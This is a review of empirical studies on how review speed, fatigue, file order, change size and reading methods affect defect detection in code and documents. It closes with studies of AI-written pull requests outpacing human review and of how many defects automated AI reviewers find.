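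This kind of data also lets researchers adjust for differences between programmers. Paulk's earlier dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005), measured ability by the density of defects that testing found in each person's first three programs. Both works used some mixed models, which can give each programmer a separate baseline and so compare a person's slower reviews with the same person's faster ones, as well as with other people's.

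After allowing for ability and other factors, Kemerer and Paulk found that the review rate had a significant effect on yield. At 200 lines an hour or slower, programmers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. This result supports the speed claim far better than the Cisco charts do, because dividing by more lines can't alone change the yield.

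The figure of 200 lines an hour was an existing recommendation, and nothing in the data shows that it is a natural limit. Paulk found that yield generally improved as reviewers slowed down, with no obvious best speed. Paulk suggests setting the rate separately for each person or weighing the cost of reading against the cost of later repairs, as McCann's model does. Even among people following the same disciplined process, quality varied by more than a factor of ten. Once Paulk accounted for these individual differences, program size only weakly predicted quality, though this result concerns defects left for testing, not review yield.

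Yield is a crude measure for a short program. If a program has only one defect, a review's yield must be 0% or 100%, and Paulk's data had peaks at both values. A pattern in the averages can therefore hide large differences between individual reviews.

A review may also be slow because the reviewer found many defects. Suppose two programmers each read 100 lines in 20 minutes, and each text has five defects. One programmer finds all five and spends three minutes correcting each, finishing in 35 minutes. The other finds one and finishes in 23 minutes. If both log the corrections as review time, the first appears to have read at 171 lines an hour with a yield of 100%, and the second at 261 lines an hour with a yield of 20%, even though they read at the same speed. Adjusting for ability wouldn't fully solve this, because the same person can find more defects in one review than in another.

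These programmers also reviewed their own work. They already knew what each part was for, which saves time, but they may have repeated the misunderstandings that led to the defects. A scientist reading a machine-written protocol has neither that knowledge nor an attachment to the work, so the same review speed may not suit both. Paulk also studied team inspections in industry and again found no clear best speed. Yield rose as teams grew from four to six people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Paulk describes these project results as indicative, not definitive.

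### Preparation time for specifications and designs

Reviewing a protocol is more like reviewing a written document than reviewing code. Of the 340 Lucent reviews that Laitenberger and colleagues analysed, 145 covered specifications, 94 covered designs and 101 covered code. Lucent measured documents in pages and code in lines, excluding comments.

Their analysis avoids the density problem by using the raw number of defects found and treating length as a separate influence. They used path analysis, in which researchers draw the causes they assume as arrows and then estimate the strength of each arrow. In their model, length can affect the number of defects found directly, and also indirectly if reviewers spend more time preparing for a longer document. An arrow's strength, called its path coefficient, is the average change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the cause rises by one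 standard deviation and the other causes stay the same.

Preparation effort was the main influence on the number of defects found, ahead of document length. Length had only a limited effect on preparation effort, which suggests that longer documents often got less time per page. Similarly, a scientist who has an hour to approve a protocol, whether it has 30 steps or 240, has less time per step for the longer one.

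Both effects levelled off. To allow for this, Laitenberger and colleagues used curves of the form

defects found = α × effort^β

where β is between 0 and 1 and α is a constant. If β were 0.5, an invented value, twice as much preparation would find 41% more defects, and it would take four times as much to find twice as many. They fitted the same kind of curve to length, and the levelling off was consistent across specifications, designs and code.

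If the exponents were 0.5 for effort and 0.2 for length, a team that doubled both preparation effort and document length would find 62% more defects, since 2 to the power of 0.7 is about 1.62. The increase would be 100% if longer documents had just as many defects per page and reviewers found the same share of them. The smaller increase could mean that longer documents have fewer defects per page or that reviewers miss a larger share. The records aren't enough to tell which, because they include only the defects reviewers found.

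The main result is also ambiguous because preparation effort was the total for all reviewers, and Lucent had no rule on how many to invite. Ten hours could mean two people reading for five hours each or five people reading for two. The analysis therefore supports putting more total hours of reading into a document, but it doesn't show whether each person should read more slowly.

Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, gathered records of 2,529 NASA inspections from 81 projects, covering requirements, designs, code and test plans. They compared meetings that kept to NASA's recommended range of pages per hour with meetings that didn't. Before 1995, inspections within the range found an average of 15.6 defects, and the others found 7.4. From 1995 onwards, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1 respectively, which is not a significant difference, though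 only 23 of the later inspections kept to the range.

The later result shows how sensitive such findings are to record-keeping. An earlier analysis had found a benefit in the newer inspections too, but the researchers then discovered that some NASA centres had entered the total hours of everyone at the meeting as the meeting's length. The benefit disappeared after they corrected this, removed implausibly long meetings and changed the statistical test. Even with correct hours, the comparison has a weakness, because meetings outside the recommended range may include some that were slower than recommended as well as some that were faster.

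In the combined records, the 36 inspections with meetings over two hours found an average of 23.6 defects, compared with 7.1 for those with shorter meetings, which seems to contradict Fagan's two-hour limit. The inspections with longer meetings also found more defects per page, but fewer per hour of labour. Shull and Seaman couldn't fully explain this. A document full of defects gives a meeting more to discuss, which would lengthen the meeting and raise the total even if nobody stayed alert for longer. Fatigue could explain the lower number per hour of labour, but so could running out of easy defects.

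### A randomised trial of team size

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) ran a trial at Lucent in which they randomly assigned the form of each of 88 code inspections. The inspections took place over 18 months and covered a compiler for a telephone switching system. Reviewers came from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Each piece of code went to one or two teams, and each team had one, two or four members. When there were two teams, the code's author sometimes had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team started.

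None of these differences significantly changed how well the inspections detected defects. This is surprising because the usual formula for independent reviewers predicts a large effect of team size. The result also seems hard to reconcile with the finding at Lucent in Nuremberg that inspections with more preparation effort tended to find more defects, since larger teams normally put in more hours.

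Part of the explanation may be that other differences between the inspections hid the effect. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, a follow-up by Porter and colleagues, found that the reviewers, the code authors and the pieces of code all had significant effects. Random assignment keeps such differences from consistently favouring one form of inspection, but it doesn't remove them. With 88 inspections divided among several forms and the density of defects found as the measure, even a useful increase in yield could have gone unnoticed.

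The trial varied the number of readers but didn't manipulate their reading speed. Doubling a team doubles the total hours of reading, but each person can still read just as fast, so the weak effect of team size doesn't rule out an effect of speed. Laitenberger and colleagues cite work by Porter's group in which individual preparation significantly affected the number of defects found. They also quote a call from the follow-up study for research on how preparation time affects the defects found, and vice versa.

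When reviewers choose their own speed, the estimated benefit of slow review can be too high or too low. Cohen gave Dr. Dobb's an example in which a manager assigns risky code to the best developers and everyone reviews it with extra care. Slow reviews would then find more defects partly because the code had more of them. But reviewers may also slow down when code is hard to understand, and they probably miss more defects in such code. In that case, slow review would seem less useful than it is. More reviews would make the estimate more precise but would not remove either bias.

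An organisation could avoid this problem by assigning reading time at random, as Porter and colleagues did with team size. If reviewers with one hour found an average of six defects per text, and reviewers with two hours found nine in the same texts, the second group's yield would be one and a half times as high, however many defects the texts contained. To measure the yields themselves, researchers need texts whose defects they already know.

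## Experiments with defects planted in code

In experiments with planted defects, unlike in industrial records, researchers know how many defects there are to find and can randomly choose which version of the text each reviewer gets. But the experiments are less realistic, since the reviewers read unfamiliar code, have little at stake, and face far more defects than usual.

### The same defect in the first file and the last

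Review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers read them in that order. According to Bacchelli (2022), reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves between files went to the next one in the list. By the time they reach the last file, they have usually been reading for a while.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's position in a code review affects which defects reviewers find. They wrote a Java code change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each, and planted one defect in the first file and another in the last. In an online experiment, 106 developers reviewed the change without knowing about the defects. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, which saw the first and last files in opposite positions. They renamed the files so that both lists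 looked alphabetical. The two faulty files were unrelated and almost the same length.

One defect was an unchecked corner case. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount according to the documentation, but the code applies it only above level 2, so customers at level 2 don't get it. The other was a missing `break` statement in code that adjusts shipping costs by country. A `break` ends the instructions for one country. Without it, the code for a British order continues into the instructions for unlisted countries, which double the shipping cost.

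| Planted defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

The odds of finding the corner case were 64% lower when its file came last. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't, so they were 34/22, or 1.55, when the file came first and 18/32, or 0.56, when it came last. The probability fell less, by 41%. Rahman, Codabux and Roy later wrote in *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) that developers were 64% less likely to detect defects in the last file, and in *Does Order Matter?* (2026) that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected. Neither statement matches the counts, and both leave out that the result concerns only one of the two defects.

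The experiment showed no significant effect of position for the missing `break`. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers can recognise this defect as a familiar pattern, whereas the corner case requires them to understand the documentation and compare it with the code. This is plausible, but there is too little data to establish that position affects the two defects differently, and the gap between the two effects could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the missing `break` that runs from odds of being found a third lower in the first file to odds three times as high.

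Comparing each person's results on the first and last files shows the general effect of position more clearly, because everyone had one defect in each. Of the 50 people who found exactly one of the two defects, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last.

Participants also had the last file on screen for less time, an average of 6.09 minutes compared with 8.58 for the first. If 61% of readers find the corner case in 8.58 minutes, the search formula predicts that 48% would find it in 6.09. The actual figure was 36%, so less time could account for about half of the fall, and declining attention might account for the rest. This split is very uncertain because there were so few participants, and because some may still have been getting used to the task while the first file was on screen.

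Most participants didn't notice the effect. After the researchers revealed the defects, 73% said that position had not influenced their chances of finding the corner case. Developers seem more worried about file order in general. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 1,355 developers, and 63.9% feared that the default order might make them miss bugs.

Fregnan and colleagues chose five files because they expected a weaker effect with fewer files and more people to give up with more files. The whole change had fewer than 280 lines, so position mattered even in a short review, at least for one defect. The experiment can't show how far yield would fall by the end of a 240-step protocol. Project histories cover longer changes, and later files receive fewer comments there too, but comments don't necessarily identify defects.

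### Defects that span distant lines

Delocalised defects can be hard to find wherever they appear. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, planted one in code that lets users rearrange the columns of a table. One file defines an operation that takes the old position first and the new one second:

`columnMoved(int from, int to)`

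Another file calls this operation with the two positions swapped:

`columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex())`

Both lines are valid code, and only a reader who compares them will see that the program confuses the two positions.

The plate assay could have a similar defect that also takes arithmetic to spot. Suppose step 4 calls for 24 samples with three wells each, or 72 wells, and in step 200 the technician is to prepare 6 ml of buffer and add 0.1 ml to every well. The buffer is enough for only 60 wells, so 12 get none.

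Dunsmore (2002), in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, studied which defects reviewers miss when related information is spread through a program. In one experiment, 41 computer science students inspected about 200 lines of Java under exam conditions for up to two hours. There were two groups with ten defects each, and students found an average of 6.3 in one and 6.7 in the other. Nine of the 11 defects visible within a limited stretch of code were each found by more than half the students, compared with only three of the nine that required information from elsewhere in the system. Two of those three clashed with what the students already knew about the program.

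This comparison uses different defects, so some of the gap may come from other sources of difficulty. Nobody in either group found a subtle defect in which the program deletes items from a list while looping over it. Finding that defect also requires knowing how Java's standard library behaves, and a student without that knowledge would have missed it no matter how close together the relevant lines were.

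The times at which students recorded each defect show how reading order affects detection. Most students seem to have read the code from top to bottom. One defect was a misplaced call to an operation defined further down, so a first-time reader couldn't yet know the call was in the wrong place. Only a third of the group found it, and nearly all of them recorded it later than its position in the code would suggest.

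Baum and colleagues tested whether finding such defects depends on working memory, the short-term store people use while processing information. Fifty developers, nearly all professionals, each reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor. The three changes contained 22 defects, six of them delocalised. Afterwards, 45 of the developers took a memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic.

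Developers with higher memory scores tended to find more delocalised defects. The rank correlation was 0.24, which means that, ignoring ties, the developer with the higher score found more of them in about 62% of pairs. For the other defects, the correlation was −0.01. Time spent reviewing was more strongly related than memory to the number of delocalised defects found, with a correlation of 0.44.

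If reviewers struggle to keep distant lines in mind, a tool could help by showing related parts next to each other. In the same experiment, the researchers randomly varied the order of the parts in the two large changes. When they kept each file together, 18 developers found a median of 8.7 defects an hour in the best order according to the researchers' theory and 5.5 in the worst, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Another 18 developers saw orders that ignored file boundaries. Their median rate was higher in the theory's best order, but their mean rate was slightly higher in its worst.

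The experiment was too small to settle this question, as the researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants. Of the 37 people who dropped out during the large reviews, 23 were looking at one of the worst orders. Those who stayed may have coped unusually well with the worst orders, which would hide some of the benefit of a better order.

### Longer changes, less time per line

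Baum and colleagues also directly compared a short text with a long one by planting the same type of defect, swapped values in a call, in both the small change and one of the large ones. Participants found it 76% of the time in the small change, which had 31 lines. In the large change, which had 490 lines, the 25 people who read it as their first large review found one such defect 36% of the time. Ten of these 25 found the defect only in the small change, and none found it only in the large change.

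Review rate rose along with length, so the lower yield on the large change may not be due to length. Participants spent an average of 8.5 minutes on the small change and 23.9 on the large one, or roughly 220 and 1,230 lines an hour. If the search formula is set to give 76% at the slower rate, it gives 22% at the faster one. The actual yield was 36%, so speed alone could explain the whole fall. However, the large change contained a lot of moved code, which people can skim, so their pace on the lines that mattered was probably slower than the average. The researchers list mental load, faster reading and lower motivation as possible explanations.

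The small change also always came first, so fatigue could have played a part. The two large changes give better evidence about fatigue because their order was random. Participants spent 30 minutes on the first one they reviewed and 21 on the second, and found an average of 3.7 and 3.0 defects. They found about 0.7 delocalised defects in each, and the swapped values were no harder to find in the second. People seem to have responded to a long session mainly by spending less time on the last review, and that alone could explain why they found fewer defects in it.

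Dunsmore's students found only about half a defect each after the first hour. By then most had already found the easier defects and some had finished, so the drop is weak evidence of fatigue. Because Dunsmore published this work in 2000, it is probably the source of the chart of declining performance that Cohen later used to support a time limit.

The developers in the working-memory experiment and Dunsmore's students chose their own pace, as reviewers did in the industrial records, so their results don't show whether extra time helps a given person. In the working-memory experiment, developers who spent 15 minutes longer reviewing tended to find about one more defect. Among Dunsmore's students, the nine who found the most defects took 71 minutes on average, while the seven who found the fewest took 89.

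Baum and colleagues considered fixing the review time but let participants choose it, because they wanted to measure defects found per hour. The nearest experiment that did impose time pressure, by Mäntylä and Itkonen, had people test a program by hand rather than read its code. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, reports that the hurried testers found fewer defects overall but more per hour.

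Mäntylä and Itkonen calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find 71% more defects for the same total effort. In the search model, dividing the same hours among more people of equal ability doesn't increase the number of defects found, so the testers probably noticed different things or worked harder under pressure. Someone also has to sort out the duplicate reports. For a scientist who approves a protocol alone, the relevant result is that each hurried tester found a smaller share of the defects.

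### Splitting a long change

Code review guidelines often advise authors to split large changes into smaller ones. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested this advice in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, with 28 professional developers and students. The participants reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a simple computer game, in seven files, with three planted defects. The changes added a new feature and reorganised existing code. The researchers randomly gave half of the participants everything in one pull request and the other half a separate pull request for each purpose. They set no time limit.

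| Outcome for each group of 14 | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

Reviewers did not find more defects when the change was split. But the groups were small, and the result is compatible with each person finding between about 0.8 fewer defects and 0.4 more. The fall in false alarms is the only statistically significant difference in the table, and it is weakened because the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. They had expected splitting to help reviewers find more defects, partly because an earlier study by Tao and Kim had found that students did better on review tasks when unrelated changes were separated.

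This experiment tested whether separating two topics makes a short text easier to review. Both groups read the same 100 lines in one session of about 14 minutes, and a text that short is unlikely to cause much fatigue or overload. The experiment therefore did not test shorter sittings, which are the usual aim of advice for long documents.

Splitting can also do harm if it separates the two halves of a delocalised defect. Dividing the 240-step assay into eight parts of 30 steps puts the sample count in step 4 in the first part and the buffer volume in step 200 in the seventh. Eight scientists who each take one part could not notice the conflict unless they compared notes. A single scientist who reads one part a day would have to remember the sample count for almost a week or write it down.

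Whether splitting is worthwhile depends on how many defects cross the boundaries. Suppose a scientist who reads the whole protocol at once finds 50% of the defects that lie within a single part and 30% of those that span two. Reading in separate parts raises the first figure to 60% but lowers the second to zero. If d is the share of defects that span two parts, splitting finds more defects overall when

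0.6 × (1 − d) > 0.5 × (1 − d) + 0.3 × d

which holds when d is below 0.25. With these invented yields, splitting a protocol with 16 defects would pay off only if fewer than four of them crossed a boundary.

For this reason, Dunsmore argues against dividing code by size alone and recommends choosing parts that depend on each other as little as possible. For the assay, that could mean keeping the sample count and all the volumes calculated from it in the same part, even if that part ends up longer than the others. Such a division may not always be possible. Dunsmore estimates that following every link from 200 lines of object-oriented code, which scatters related information more than other kinds of code do, could easily multiply the amount to read by ten.

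### Checklists and other reading methods

A checklist could help reviewers with long texts by listing what to look for, so that they have less to keep in mind. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) tested strategies of this kind. The Swiss research magazine Horizons reports that the experiment had about 70 participants and that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient. But a reviewer can find more defects per hour and still miss a larger share by stopping earlier.

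Checklists may help less with delocalised defects. Dunsmore argues that typical checklist questions, such as whether the code closes every file it opens, encourage people to look at one place at a time. A more specific question might avoid this. For example, to answer whether each prepared volume is enough for all the wells, the reader of the plate assay would have to go back to the sample count.

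Dunsmore also developed a method that makes reviewers follow the links between parts of the code. They start with the parts that depend least on others and write a short summary of what each one does, looking up whatever they need to understand it. Later reviewers can read the summary instead of tracing the links again. According to Baum and colleagues, the method had no significant effect on the share of defects found in the experiments.

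Another approach, perspective-based reading, gives each reader a role. For example, one person might examine the code as its future tester and write test cases along the way. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) compared this approach with checklists in three studies involving 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. Pairs of reviewers found more distinct defects with perspective-based reading and spent less effort on each one. Active reading may have helped, and the different roles may also have helped by reducing the overlap between the two readers. A scientist working alone would get only the benefit of active reading. Because the comparison was a quasi-experiment, it doesn't rule out differences between the groups as firmly as full random assignment would.

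Requirements documents resemble protocols more than code does because they are written in ordinary language. Results for them are mixed. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich cite experiments in which students and professionals found more defects when each reader had instructions for finding one class of defect than when they used a checklist or no method. Two other experiments with students did not confirm this advantage. The researchers who ran them thought the students knew too little about the subject and had too many new things to learn at once.

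## Project histories before and after AI-written code

Project histories cover longer changes than the experiments with planted defects, and they record reviews done under ordinary working conditions. They show how many files and lines a change had, how the review tool ordered the files, who commented, who approved the change and when, and which later changes fixed the same code.

Project histories don't show silent reading, so a reviewer who studies a file and finds nothing leaves the same record as one who never opens it. Timestamps are a poor measure of reading time, because a change may wait a day before someone reads it for five minutes. Histories also leave out any defect that nobody has found. Comments don't supply this missing information. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study at Microsoft in which only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to possible defects.

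### File order and number of files

After surveying developers about file order, Rahman and colleagues looked for its effects in the histories of 182 GitHub projects. They collected 330,343 pull requests that changed at least two files and had been merged, or added to the shared code. From these, they identified 756,814 cases where a file went through review and changed again later.

They counted a file as having an escaped defect if the next pull request that touched it included a bug fix to that file. They identified bug fixes by searching developers' descriptions of their changes for words such as "bug", "error" and "crash". By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had an escaped defect, compared with 61.5% in thirtieth position. The direction matches the experiment with 106 developers, but the effect is tiny. The correlation between position and later fixes was 0.022, where 0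 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Rates near 60% suggest that the measure counts many fixes besides those for defects that reviewers missed. The next fix may repair a fault older than the reviewed change or in a different part of the file. Two experienced developers checked 384 of the labels and agreed with nearly all of them, but they were judging whether a change fixed a bug, not whether the earlier review had missed it.

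A simple formula shows what such noise can do. Let p be the share of files with a defect that escaped the review, and f the share of the remaining files that the measure flags anyway because of an unrelated fix. If the measure catches every real case, then

observed rate = p + f × (1 − p)

If f is 50% at every position, the observed rates imply that p is 13% in first position and 23% in thirtieth, which would be a large effect. The same rates would also occur if p is 10% everywhere and f rises from 52% to 57%, in which case position has no effect on review. This second case is possible because alphabetical order isn't random, and some kinds of file need more fixes than others. Rahman and colleagues did not adjust for how complex the files were or how often they changed.

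Part of the difference may also come from the size of the pull requests, since only those with at least 30 files have a thirtieth position. In pull requests with 20 or more files, the rate across all files was above 59%, so much of the rise could reflect the size of the pull request rather than a file's position in it.

The rate did not rise steadily with size. It was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files and fell to 35.1% for those with ten. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context, while very large ones spread their attention too thinly. Alternatively, many small changes may be repairs to troublesome code, which would need more repairs however well someone reviewed it. The researchers advise against treating ten files as an ideal.

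They also found that each additional file reduced the odds of a given file getting any comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would cut those odds by 60%. Reviewers may be running out of attention, but spreading the same number of comments over more files could alone produce this drop, as with the density of defects found. If reviewers left one comment per change, it would cover half the files in a two-file change but only a tenth of those in a ten-file change.

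Files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, after adjustment for the number of files. Reviewers probably comment more on difficult code, which is also more likely to need repair, so this result doesn't mean that comments are useless.

### Whether review measures predict later defects

Researchers argued over such records long before AI wrote much code. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied releases of three open-source projects, the largest being Qt, a framework for building applications. They counted the defects developers fixed in each component during the six months after a release. They tested whether review records helped explain these counts, after allowing for factors such as the component's size and its earlier defects.

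Components with a smaller share of reviewed changes tended to have more defects, but the relationship was significant in only two of four releases. Among components in which every change had been reviewed, those with more undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases with enough data. The largest estimate was for Qt 5.0, where a typical component would have five additional defects (rounded up to a whole number) if developers had approved at least 84% of their own changes without anyone else's approval.

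They also tested review speed, counting a review as hasty if approval came so soon after the upload that the reviewer must have read faster than 200 lines an hour, the limit that Kemerer and Paulk had examined. The share of hasty reviews was significantly related to defects in only one of the three releases. This is weak evidence either way about the speed claim, because the measure misses some hasty reviews. If a 100-line change waits until the next day and then gets one minute of reading, the review does not count as hasty.

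*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated a later version of this analysis with the same Qt data and applied it to Google's Chrome browser. The effects of the review measures changed from release to release and depended heavily on which of several overlapping measures the analysts kept. For Qt 5.0, the model accounted for 62% of the variation in defects with the review measures and 61% without them. Earlier defects, size and authorship were the strongest predictors. After discussing the results with the team, McIntosh agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

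Krutauz and colleagues also used Bayesian networks, which map how measures depend on one another, and found no direct link between the review measures and later defects. Undiscussed changes, for example, were more common in files with many earlier defects, and those files also had more defects after release.

The replication does not rule out an effect of careful review. Poor past reviews may have caused some of the earlier defects, so adjusting for those defects could remove part of a real effect. The review measures are also poor substitutes for reading time and attention, which neither group could observe.

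### A company where writing outran review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recorded case of code being written faster than it can be reviewed, at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

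By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People still reviewed more pull requests than before, because the total number of pull requests had tripled. The table applies the shares to 100 pull requests at the start and 310 at the end.

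| Type of human review | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

On these rough figures, people commented on more pull requests than before, but the number with no human comment quadrupled, from 61 to 245. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. A fixed amount of time for close reading would produce this pattern, although some silent approvals may have followed careful reading too.

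Among pull requests that got a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the rise in volume. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by having work bypass human review, not by reviewing faster.

Despite all this, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end than at the start.

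One interpretation is that code quality did not decline. AI tools may have written code with fewer defects, automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or people may have skipped reviewing mainly the safest changes. Any of these would mean that much of the earlier human review did little to prevent serious defects.

The other reading is that most escaped defects never lead to a revert. Teams tend to revert changes that visibly break something, but they may repair smaller defects with new code or never notice them. Suppose 4% of changes contain an escaped defect and the team reverts a quarter of those changes, for a revert rate of 1%. If the share with escaped defects doubles to 8% but the team reverts only an eighth of them, because AI has made repairs quick, the revert rate is still 1%.

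Other figures from the company could support this second reading. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, a developer opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written code or cleared a backlog of old defects.

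They checked whether AI-written changes led to more repairs than others. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging another change, and 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. Developers were therefore busier after merging AI-written changes, but bug fixes increased by about as much as new features.

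This check compares changes by the same author in the same month. If less thorough review let more defects through in both AI-written and other changes, the comparison would not show it. The check is therefore better evidence about AI-written code than about the effect of losing human review.

He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say that reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The steady revert rate makes a surge of severe failures unlikely, but it can't show whether yield fell, because nobody counted the defects in the code under review.

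*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI research projects. Human review was typically less common for pull requests with signs of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

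### Tracing fixes to the changes they repair

Checking what each later fix repaired is a more direct way to count escaped defects. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) did this for pull requests by five AI coding agents and compared them with human-written ones from the same projects. They first looked for bug fixes that edited any of the same files in the following 30 days. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had at least one such fix.

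Two of the researchers then read a sample of these pairs and judged whether the fix repaired something the original change had introduced. A language model judged the rest, and it agreed with a human judge about as often as the two humans agreed with each other. Only 4.5% of the agent pull requests had a fix that passed this test. About four in five of the agent pull requests with a candidate fix had none that passed. Rahman and colleagues similarly relied on shared files but did not check whether each fix repaired the original change, which supports the suspicion that their rates near 60% are mostly noise.

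Over the same period, 3.7% of agent pull requests and 2.3% of human ones needed a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Counting all candidate fixes instead lowered the ratio to 1.41. Unrelated fixes seem to have made the difference look smaller, as they might in the file-order data.

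The higher rate for agents could come from worse code, lighter review or both. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the rate for current agents may differ.

The study also compared review times, measured as in the earlier studies by how long a review stayed open, not how long anyone spent reading. Across all projects, agent pull requests that later needed a confirmed fix had slightly shorter reviews and fewer review comments and decisions. When the researchers compared pull requests within the same project and allowed for the number of files, review time had no significant effect, and pull requests with more review activity were more likely to need a fix. The overall pattern is therefore weak evidence for slower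 review. Projects with quick reviews probably differ from others in many ways, and difficult changes attract more discussion.

Even a count of confirmed fixes understates the number of defects, because it omits those that took more than 30 days to repair and those that nobody noticed. Software that scans code for known kinds of problem can find defects that people missed, but only of those kinds. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) applies such a scanner to 1,210 merged bug fixes by AI agents. The fixes introduced new problems, mostly ones that make code harder to maintain, and being merged did not reliably indicate quality. Agents whose fixes had more problems mostly wrote larger changes, and the differences between agents largely disappeared when problems were measured relative to the amount of code changed.

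### What automated reviewers add

If people can't keep up, software might do more of the reviewing. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 GitHub projects, from before the release of ChatGPT to February 2026. It distinguishes early AI reviewers, which comment on the submitted change, from agents, which can also look up other parts of the project and run tools.

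In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, the time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines once agents took part. In projects that moved rapidly to agents, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. A third group, which had relied heavily on the early AI reviewers, did not get significantly faster. Measuring time per thousand lines exaggerates the speedup if changes get longer, and agents in the first two groups were more often involved in large changes. But in those groups, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents were less likely to last more than two days, so at least part of the speedup seems real.

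Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality, which they measured by warning signs in the review process, such as a missing description or a very large change. Between 78% and 94% of reviews involving AI had at least one of these signs, compared with 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone. Most of the difference came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI tool that reviews every pull request triggers this sign automatically, so the result isn't evidence that more defects escaped.

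In 75% to 95% of the study's reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agents inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person replied with one short comment. In one case, the person said they could not reproduce the bug but thought the change looked reasonable, and the project merged it. Such decisions are quick because the person reads the summary and perhaps little else.

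Other work suggests that the effect of AI review on merge speed depends on who wrote the code. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), human-written pull requests had about a 4% higher rate of merging at any given time when GitHub's Copilot reviewed them, while the rate for bot-written pull requests was 21.5% lower. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that related code changes followed more often when people reviewed human-written code than when AI agents took part in the review conversation.

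*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how many defects an automated reviewer finds, which none of the studies above does. It uses 1,000 past changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people found during the original review or after the change merged. The researchers gave AI agents each change as it stood before the repair, without saying that it contained a bug, and checked whether the agent's five most important comments identified the bug.

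The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that had escaped them. The second figure matters more for a combined review because it shows that the agent can find many defects that people miss. It also makes the optimistic reading of He and colleagues' revert data more plausible, since automated review could have replaced some of the lost human scrutiny. But the best overall result rose from 47.7% with a model from February 2026 to 71.9% with one from July, after the company's records had ended in April. Agents also did much worse on 800 similar tasks from private company code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

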